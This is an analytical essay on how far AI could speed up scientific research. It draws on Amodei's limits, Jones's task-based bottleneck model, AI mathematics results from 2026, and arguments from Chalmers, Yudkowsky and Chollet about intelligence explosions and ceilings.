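One of the five limits Amodei lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells take days to grow, and trials in people can take years. A project that needs ten six-month rounds of animal experiments, each planned from the results of the last, takes at least five years however clever the researchers are.

Another limit is a shortage of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are also too complex to predict far ahead. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements twice as accurate extend the forecast by two days, and extending it by 20 days requires measurements about a thousand times as accurate. The last two limits are the laws of physics and human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials.

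Some of these limits are temporary. Physicists can build a bigger accelerator, and governments can change the rules for trials. Amodei therefore expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but thinks AI will find ways around most of them later. He imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and guesses that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

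He gives several reasons for expecting a tenfold gain. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few people often make these discoveries, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

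Repeated success is weaker evidence than it looks, because early success also brings money and reputation, which can help produce later success. The CRISPR delay is better evidence that insight was missing, but it is a single case chosen in hindsight. Amodei has a commercial interest in a high estimate, though he openly calls his a guess.

### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones, who also developed the idea of the burden of knowledge, turned Amodei's question into a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a large set of tasks. To develop a cancer drug, for example, researchers have to identify a mutation, work out the structure of a protein, find a compound that acts on it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people.

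In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine does more work for the same money than a person would. It then divides a fixed budget among the tasks so as to make progress as fast as possible. The idea production function becomes

dA/dt = c · A^φ · R

R is an average of the output on all the tasks, and the bottleneck parameter θ determines which kind of average. Suppose output on two equally important tasks starts at 1, and a new machine raises it to 100 on one of them. If θ is 1, R is the ordinary average, 50.5, and high output on one task makes up for low output on the other. If θ is 0, R is the geometric mean, 10. If θ is −1, R is the harmonic mean, 1.98, and even unlimited output on the improved task would raise it only to 2. As θ falls further,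 R approaches the output on the weaker task.

Progress in this model is proportional to the budget, which leaves out duplicated work between researchers. Such duplication would make the gains smaller than the model predicts.

Jones uses "machine intelligence" to mean how much work a machine completes on the tasks it performs. Doubling this has a clear meaning, unlike doubling an IQ, but it is closer to doubling a researcher's speed than to giving the researcher ideas that nobody else would have had.

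### Why the elasticity cannot exceed 1

Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, and the machines become 1 per cent more productive. It can then get the same work from them for about 1 per cent less, which saves a third of 1 per cent of its budget. If it spreads the saving over all its tasks, it makes a third of 1 per cent more progress. The elasticity of progress with respect to machine intelligence therefore equals the machines' share of research spending. The elasticity cannot exceed 1, because a laboratory cannot spend more than its whole budget on machines.

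Jones puts the machine share at about a third, because labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and international statistics. But the remaining third also pays for buildings and materials, so the share that AI could improve is smaller.

If θ is negative, the elasticity also falls as machines get better, because their tasks become cheaper and the laboratory moves money to the tasks that people do. With θ at −1, doubling machine intelligence lowers the machines' share of spending from 33 to 26 per cent, and a hundredfold increase lowers it to 5 per cent. At that point, a further 1 per cent improvement in the machines speeds up progress by only 0.05 per cent.

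### Twice the intelligence and unlimited intelligence

If machine intelligence is multiplied by m, the rate of progress is multiplied by

(1 − (1 − m^(−b)) · s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ−1)

Here s is the machines' share of spending before the change. If s is one third and θ is −1, then b is one half. Progress is then 1.23 times as fast if machine intelligence doubles, 1.68 times as fast if it increases tenfold, and 2.25 times as fast if it is unlimited.

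The limit of 2.25 can be worked out for a project whose tasks are done one after another. When θ is −1 and the budget is divided in the best way, the machine tasks take a third of the time and a third of the money. Perfect machines eliminate that time, so the project runs 1.5 times as fast. They also free a third of the budget, and spending it on more people makes the remaining tasks 1.5 times as fast, for a total speedup of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If money cannot speed up the remaining tasks, perhaps because there is nobody suitable to hire, the limit is only 1.5.

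With s at one third, doubling machine intelligence makes progress between 1.20 and 1.26 times as fast for any θ of 0 or below. The value of θ matters much more if intelligence is unlimited. Progress could then be at most 1.5 times as fast if the weakest task alone determines it, 2.25 times as fast if θ is −1 and 3.4 times as fast if θ is −0.5. If θ is 0 or above, there is no limit.

These figures are for a case in which every machine improves. Jones also considers a case in which AI does half of the machine tasks, while telescopes, centrifuges and other equipment do the rest and do not improve. Unlimited intelligence would then make progress 1.44 times as fast, and doubling intelligence would make it about 1.11 times as fast.

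Even a modest acceleration would matter if it lasted. A 44 per cent increase would raise annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent. Over 150 years, living standards would rise about 50-fold instead of about 15-fold. But Jones expects the initial boost to fade in fields where φ is below 1, because faster progress brings researchers to harder problems sooner. Growth would stay at 2.6 per cent only if research effort kept growing or the machines kept improving.

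### Giving machines more of the tasks

So far, machines have become better only at the tasks they already do. They can also take over tasks from people. If h is the share of today's human tasks that people still do, unlimited machine intelligence multiplies the rate of progress by

(h · (1 − s))^(−1/b)

The table below shows the combined effect of better machines and more automation. It uses Jones's assumptions that machines now do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the spending, with θ at −1. Each figure is a multiple of the present rate of progress.

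| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Machines as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 3.8 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 4.5 | 22.5 | No limit |

When machines take over 90 per cent of the human tasks and do them perfectly, the tasks left for people are ones that used to take a fifteenth of the project's time and a fifteenth of its budget. The whole budget can now go to those tasks, so progress is 15 times 15, or 225, times as fast.

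In the bottom row, machines take the whole budget and the elasticity is 1, so doubling their intelligence doubles progress. In the other rows, progress less than doubles. But a smarter machine may also be able to do new tasks. If doubling machine intelligence lets machines do half of the tasks that humans did before, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast, which is slightly more than proportional.

Under these assumptions, the tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects in biology requires machines to take over at least 53 per cent of human research tasks. If they take over 80 per cent, machines ten times as good as today's are almost enough. Amodei expects AI to do nearly everything a biologist does, including directing experiments through robots or human assistants. But an AI system that directs an experiment takes over only the planning, and the cells still take as long to grow.

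New tools may also create new tasks for people, such as deciding what to do with much more data. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out that computers transformed important calculations in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the research.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The main estimate of θ comes from a study of research teams. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) gave individual scientists and inventors an index based on citations, then looked at how a team's success depended on its members' indices. They found that the impact of joint work was typically close to the harmonic mean of these indices, so it depended more on the weaker members. For example, if one scientist has an index of 10 and a co-author has 90, their ordinary average is 50, but their harmonic mean is only 18. Ahmadpoor and Jones analysed hundreds of fields separately and found that θ was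 below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field.

This is good evidence about teams but weaker evidence about machines. As Jones notes, the study varied the people in a team, not the quality of its equipment, although he thinks the same principles apply. Co-authors also differ from tasks, because a strong scientist can correct a weak colleague's draft, but nobody can make up for a missing telescope by thinking harder.

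Scientists also choose their collaborators and projects. If leading scientists give inexperienced colleagues their minor projects, the joint papers will get few citations because the projects were minor, and the estimate of θ will be too low. Even if the estimate is right for people, using it to calculate the effect of unlimited intelligence means applying it far outside the range of the data.

Jones also argues that a rocket without an engine does not fly, however good its other parts are, and that in many projects one serious mistake ruins everything. These examples show that θ is 0 or below, but not that it is −1. At 0, a complete failure at one task still stops all progress, yet improving the other tasks can raise progress without limit.

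In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones says that the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while productivity across the economy has roughly tripled. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economists do not seem to be learning about the economy ten times as fast as before. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, solved one important step in drug design, but the remaining steps still take most of the effort.

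These examples suggest that bottlenecks are strong, but they don't show exactly how strong. Discoveries may have been getting harder to make while computers improved, in which case progress would have slowed much more without better computers. Jones also admits that progress in economics is hard to measure. A θ of −1 is therefore a reasonable working assumption, and the ceilings of 2.25 and 225 are not measurements.

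### Fewer experiments, and substitutes for them

The ceilings also depend on the assumption that smarter machines leave the remaining tasks unchanged. More capable researchers might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. Suppose a project takes three years of thinking and six one-year experiments, run one after another. If the thinking became instantaneous, the project would take six years instead of nine, making it 1.5 times as fast. If better planning also cut the number of experiments to three, the project would take three years, making it three times as fast.

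Amodei makes this point briefly, suggesting that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments and use the second to settle the most important questions. Drug research has benefited from better screening, which supports him. But planning cannot remove the need for evidence. The engineer looking for one break among a million segments of cable needed 20 tests with two possible answers each, because 19 tests can produce only about 524,000 combinations of answers, too few to distinguish a million segments. A more intelligent engineer could use fewer tests only by already knowing where cables tend to break, or by inventing a test that reveals more.

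Intelligence may help most in inventing better tests. Amodei suggests that researchers could learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or develop simulations that predict what a drug will do in people. In ageing research, they could use a reliable biological marker of how fast people age instead of waiting for them to die.

Researchers would still have to check such substitutes against what happens in people, at least at first. A drug might change a marker of ageing without lengthening life, and researchers would have to follow the people taking it for many years to be sure. Amodei accepts that scientists might double the human lifespan within a decade without yet knowing it. Once researchers have a test they can trust, though, they can use it on thousands of candidate drugs, so one slow study can speed up many later ones.

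### Mathematics and drug trials

Fields differ greatly in how much of their work intelligence can speed up. Pure mathematics needs hardly any equipment or experiments. If AI could do nearly all of a mathematician's tasks, the field would be close to the bottom row of the table, where progress rises in proportion to machine intelligence. People might still limit progress, because they need time to understand the proofs and decide which problems are worth solving.

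Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that AI can design, test and revise a program thousands of times without the physical tests that chips and drugs need. Some software research still needs scarce resources, including the computing power that AI researchers use for experiments.

Clinical trials slow drug development. Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a large trial can distinguish so small a benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Better drugs would therefore make trials smaller and often quicker. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. However, those vaccines had unusual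 advantages, including enormous funding and a disease spreading so fast that the benefit soon showed.

In The Korea Times article *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the management scholar Gautam Mukunda argues that intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and coding. Living systems can take years to respond to a treatment, and he thinks greater intelligence might find more treatments that work but could not remove the wait. He adds that people apply intelligence first where feedback is fastest, so the remaining problems are those where intelligence helps least.

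Amodei and Mukunda may each be right about different drugs. A small trial can quickly show that a drug shrinks tumours within weeks. But a drug meant to prevent dementia 20 years later needs a long trial, even if it works perfectly, unless researchers find an earlier sign that it is working.

### The Manhattan Project's budget

Mukunda's main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It brought many of the world's best physicists to a laboratory at Los Alamos. But the historian Alex Wellerstein, on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), estimates that at most a couple of thousand people worked there, far fewer than at the plants that made uranium and plutonium. In his cost breakdown on the same blog, the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford took 84 per cent of the almost $2 billion spent by the end of 1945, while Los Alamos took 4 per cent and a separate budget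 line for research and development took another 4. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb", according to the Korea Times.

Applying Jones's rule to the 8 per cent spent on Los Alamos and the research line gives an elasticity of about 0.08 for the project's progress with respect to its scientists' productivity. By this estimate, doubling their productivity would have made the project only about 5 per cent faster. The example shows that faster thinking can help little when most of the work is industrial production. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because much of the money paid for making materials by methods that scientists had already worked out.

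The scientists' share of the budget also understates how much their ideas mattered. Without the discovery of nuclear fission, there would have been no reason to build the plants, and physicists' choices affected what the plants cost. Oak Ridge had three plants that separated uranium in different ways, because nobody could be sure which would work. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the electromagnetic plant alone cost $478 million, more than six times as much as Los Alamos. If abler physicists could have shown at the start that this plant was unnecessary, they would have saved several times the cost of their own laboratory, but the project would still have needed at least one of the others.

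## What AI systems doing research show

AI allows something close to a controlled experiment on how the amount and quality of thinking affect discovery. A company can run one copy of a model on a problem or ten thousand copies, for a minute or a week, and then give the same problem to a stronger model. Economists can't rerun the twentieth century with half as many researchers, and psychologists can't raise a scientist's IQ while keeping everything else about that scientist the same. Results from 2026, mostly in mathematics, allow a first comparison between running a model more and using a stronger one.

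### Exponentially more computing for steady gains

An earlier study, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), could compare only amounts of computing. It examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that more computing power, together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it, accounted for half or more of all improvement. Each extra unit of computing had only a tiny effect, but the amount used had grown by 38 to 145 per cent a year since 1990, enough to multiply it between 25-fold and nearly 8,000-fold in ten years. The cost rose more slowly because chip prices fell.

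In the search models, each doubling of attempts also improves the best result by a similar or shrinking amount. Most of this evidence is about the quantity of search, since a chess program with twice the computing power evaluates more positions but no more accurately.

Each of those programs did one job, but AI companies now give general language models unsolved problems. The companies can vary both which model they use and how long it thinks. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that extending a model's thinking time from minutes to hours brought surprising gains.

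### A second run or a newer model

The research organisation Epoch AI has a set of very hard mathematics problems with known but mostly unpublished answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, a later version solved 15.

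If every further doubling of runs also added a third, GPT-5 Pro would have needed about nine runs to match its successor. It would probably have needed more, because later runs would increasingly solve problems that earlier runs had already solved.

Newer models soon surpassed both. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on a corrected version of the set. Once models can solve almost all of a test, it can measure little further improvement, so attention has moved to open problems.

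### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and AI companies often announce solutions to them. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Even when solutions are new, companies rarely disclose how many problems they tried.

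*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on a list of conjectures fixed in advance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who had no part in the economic studies of research productivity, runs a website that listed 652 unsolved Erdős problems. He chose 68 that he thought especially difficult and interesting. Each model made one attempt at every conjecture, working alone and offline, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

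OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Conjecture | Astra's result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
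| No. 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Erdős raised the first of these in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He thought the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

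All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending eleven times as much brought 2.5 times as many solutions, an elasticity of about 0.4. The true elasticity may be lower. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used a temporary figure, which was about half the real one. At the real price, the failed attempts in the benchmark run cost around $550 each and the whole run about $37,000. Astra also solved three conjectures in that run, not two, but its disproof of the first cost $405, too much to count under the rules. Going from three solutions at $37,000 to five at $220,000 gives an elasticity of about 0.3.

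Both estimates rest on five solved conjectures and on attempts that varied in budget and set-up. They still show why extra runs can bring so little. Ten of Astra's 14 successes were solutions to the same two conjectures. If the 14 had been spread at random across the 61 conjectures Astra tried more than once, they would have solved about a dozen different ones. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of No. 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of No. 126 another three. The repeated runs therefore found some new methods but did not increase the number of conjectures solved.

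Astra solved Nos. 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. These repeated results are good evidence of a real difference in ability, though two solved problems against none could easily be luck if each model had tried only once. Each of Astra's successes also used less text than GPT-5.6 Sol could produce for $300, since Astra costs about twice as much per word. We can't estimate how many copies of Sol would equal one Astra, because Sol solved neither problem.

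The scores may understate what all five models can do, since turning a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page AI proof about distances between points, which took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean.

Two months later, by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, many of them in a single release from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI had begun training a new internal model on 28 August. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which this model solved nearly 48 per cent of a selection of open problems, almost three times Astra's best result. That gain is much larger than any Astra made on the Erdős conjectures from a doubling of spending. However, OpenAI chose the problems, and outsiders can't run the model.

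### Who thought of asking?

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the AI system Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions, built from polynomials, that move points around in space. It says that if such a function changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse it. The counterexample is a function in three dimensions that sends several points to the same place, so nothing can reverse it. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the conjecture is therefore false in every dimension above two, though the two-dimensional case remains open.

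The counterexample can be checked without relying on Anthropic. The function is short enough to fit in a social media post, and several mathematicians have checked it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed it with Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

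Asking the right question can be a large part of the work. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from its Astra model. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Alpöge then said Claude Fable, a publicly available model, had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours without internet access. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz infers that getting a result often takes little more than asking the right question and letting a model work on it.

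Alpöge works for a competitor, so his comparison needs an independent check. The comparison also gave Fable an advantage, because an AI system had already solved those ten problems, and a researcher who knows which problems are solvable doesn't waste time on the others. But if Alpöge is right, part of Astra's apparent lead came from OpenAI having tried those problems first.

### The 722 manuscripts

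On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that its internal model had written on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results came from one fixed procedure.

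If each of the 372 corresponds to one of the problems posed, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of them. The three hours apply only to the successes, so if failed attempts took equally long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of thinking time for each problem on which it reported progress. That is still very little by the standards of human research.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, regards such claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results. If the claim holds up, these papers are the best evidence so far that a stronger model can make discoveries without running an enormous number of copies.

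Some of the results have been checked more thoroughly than others. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

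A correct proof may still teach mathematicians little. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and would have thrown it away as an editor. Other researchers can't easily build on proofs they can't follow, so the number of theorems can rise much faster than the field's understanding.

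In late October OpenAI made still larger claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* lists among them a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle. The company also claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. A third claim is a 1,147-page proof concerning the mathematical basis of particle physics. OpenAI is withholding that proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so for now it remains only a claim.

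### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI used far more computing power on the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, and a proof either way would earn a million dollars. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can break down.

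Báo Gia Lai's *OpenAI công bố lời giải AI cho bài toán Navier–Stokes* reports that nearly 100 agents first solved a simpler version of the problem that leaves out friction. This took them about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours. OpenAI then moved more computing to the full problem, and about 10,000 agents worked on it at once. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, so the full problem took at most about 880,000 agent-hours. One agent would need about 100 years to work that many hours, and might never find the proof. Nobody has reported the same search with 1,000 agents, or with 10,000 copies of Astra, so the effect of the number of copies can't be separated from the effect of the model's quality.

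Other people's ideas may also have contributed. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of several AI models, and had a breakthrough in mid-August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that rumours of solutions inspired its own effort. The rumours were useful in themselves because they suggested that such problems were within reach. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had also trained the model on drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into its software. OpenAI says it did not access their data.

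Mathematicians generally trust the result because it has a Lean proof. But according to the Hindustan Times article, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. If so, the model may have found two proofs, and the one in the paper hasn't been checked by computer.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* puts the cost in the millions of dollars. It also reports a concern from the mathematician Terence Tao, who says understanding why an approach worked often matters more to mathematics than the answer. Companies rarely publish their models' failed approaches, although these can lead to later discoveries.

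### Laboratories and judgement

Results outside mathematics are much less impressive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models, and the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group. Only about nine people finished across both groups, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The models also dated from mid-2025, well before the advances in mathematics. The trial suggests that good advice did not make up for a lack of practical skill, but it doesn't show what current models could do for an experienced biologist.

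In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The discovery may be real and Claude's part in it useful, but it also relied on the group's research, and nobody has measured how much Claude added.

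AI systems can also complete a study and still get its substance wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second model did about as well on one of the questions. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that agents' ability to carry out research has grown faster than their judgement about what makes a result convincing, which Lean can't check.

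### More papers and more code

Most scientists use AI as an assistant. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao and colleagues studied 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower than research that did not.

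Productive scientists in well-funded laboratories may be the first to adopt new tools, so the threefold difference does not isolate the effect of AI. The narrower range of topics is a reason not to add up the individual gains. If AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, more of them will work on the same problems and some of their extra papers will duplicate each other.

*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used preprints to track researchers before and after they appeared to start writing with AI. Their output rose by between 24 and 89 per cent, depending on their field and background. But among papers written with AI, more sophisticated writing was no longer a sign of better research, so some of the extra papers may reflect faster writing. Mathematicians have also taken up AI quickly. The share of their preprints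 that acknowledge using it rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, though Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that only 6 per cent credit it with a substantial contribution to the research.

The steps between work and results are easier to see in software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Taken at face value, the two percentages imply an elasticity of about a quarter for releases with respect to coding. This is consistent with the bottleneck model, in which the remaining tasks limit total output when one task becomes much faster.

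### Converting a stronger model into copies

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training, tools and price, so even a fair comparison can't show which of these changes caused the difference in their results. A higher score also doesn't show how much intelligence rose. But researchers could measure how many copies of an old model it takes to match a new one by giving both the same problems and raising the old model's budget until the scores were equal.

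If the old model caught up at ten times the budget, the new model would be worth about ten copies of it on those problems. If the old model never caught up, the new one would have an ability that copies can't replace. The Erdős results suggest such an ability for two conjectures, but the weaker models had only one attempt at each. Adamczewski and Bloom call for systematic tests of how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts. Running those tests on several models would show how many copies of an older model a newer one is worth, at least for problems whose answers a computer can check.

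## Do the findings extend to minds far beyond the human range?

The studies of gifted people cover a narrow range of ability. A perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad is only 2.3 standard deviations above the contestants' average, and nobody has tested a person ten standard deviations above it. AI systems have recently passed people in parts of mathematics, but they have not been far ahead for long enough to show how intelligence far above the human range affects discovery. Claims about such minds are therefore based on theory, human evolution and the early record of AI systems helping to build their successors.

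### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

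1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each step in Chalmers's argument assumes that no disaster, ban or lack of interest stops intelligent systems from building others. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two.

He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could eventually imitate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he points out that programmers can usually improve a working program. An exact copy of a human brain might be an exception, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent. Under the third premise, a machine more intelligent than its designers can design a better machine than they could, that machine can do the same, and so on.

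This last step needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In economic terms, the elasticity must be at least 1 for research on AI design. The thesis would fail if intelligence had an upper limit, if more intelligent systems were not better designers, or if returns diminished. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even an endless series of such gains would raise intelligence by only 21 per cent in total. If every generation instead gained 10 per cent, intelligence would rise a hundredfold in 49 generations.

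These percentages are meaningful only if intelligence has a suitable scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He therefore offers a second version of the argument that doesn't rely on any measure of intelligence. It needs one ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. This avoids the problem of scale, but someone still has to show that better programmers would also be better scientists.

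### Evidence from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human evolution is evidence of large returns to greater intelligence. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly the same parts, yet only humans have built telescopes and developed vaccines. Natural selection produced the difference in a few million years, without foresight. If each further gain in intelligence had required far more trial and error than the last, the growth of our ancestors' brains should have nearly stopped early on. Instead, brains grew from about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago to about 1,350 today. The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so the additional tissue must have kept improving survival or reproduction enough to outweigh its energy use.

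Natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and a larger brain can do that without producing any discoveries. Brains had reached about their present size by 200,000 years ago, yet almost all of science has come in the last few centuries. Brains of about the same size therefore produced very different amounts of discovery, depending on what people already knew.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, gave much more of the credit to culture, meaning people's ability to copy and build on one another's discoveries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich later collected cases of intelligent people who failed without the right inherited knowledge. In one case, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger in 1861 in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. They ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha but apparently didn't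 prepare it in the way that made it safe.

Culture cannot explain everything either. In the 1940s and 1950s two American psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and she learned to say about four words. A human brain and human culture each achieve little without the other, so it makes no sense to divide the credit between them. If a modest change in brains made it possible to accumulate knowledge, that change had an enormous effect, but the gain may have been possible only once. AI systems already learn from the human written record, as people do, so a machine three times as capable as a person, on whatever scale, would not repeat the step from no accumulated knowledge to some.

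### The case for a ceiling

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence has an upper bound. He regards intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into skill at new tasks, and no mind can extract more information from its experience than the experience contains. He wrote that increasing intelligence is therefore more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller, because polishing a nearly round ball changes little.

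The search for a break in a cable of a million segments has a bound of this kind, at 20 tests. An engineer who already needs only 25 tests can save at most five by becoming more intelligent, while one who checks segments at random can save far more. How much greater intelligence would help therefore depends on how close people already are to the bound. Chollet thinks the most intelligent people are close, though not quite there, but he offered no measurement of the distance.

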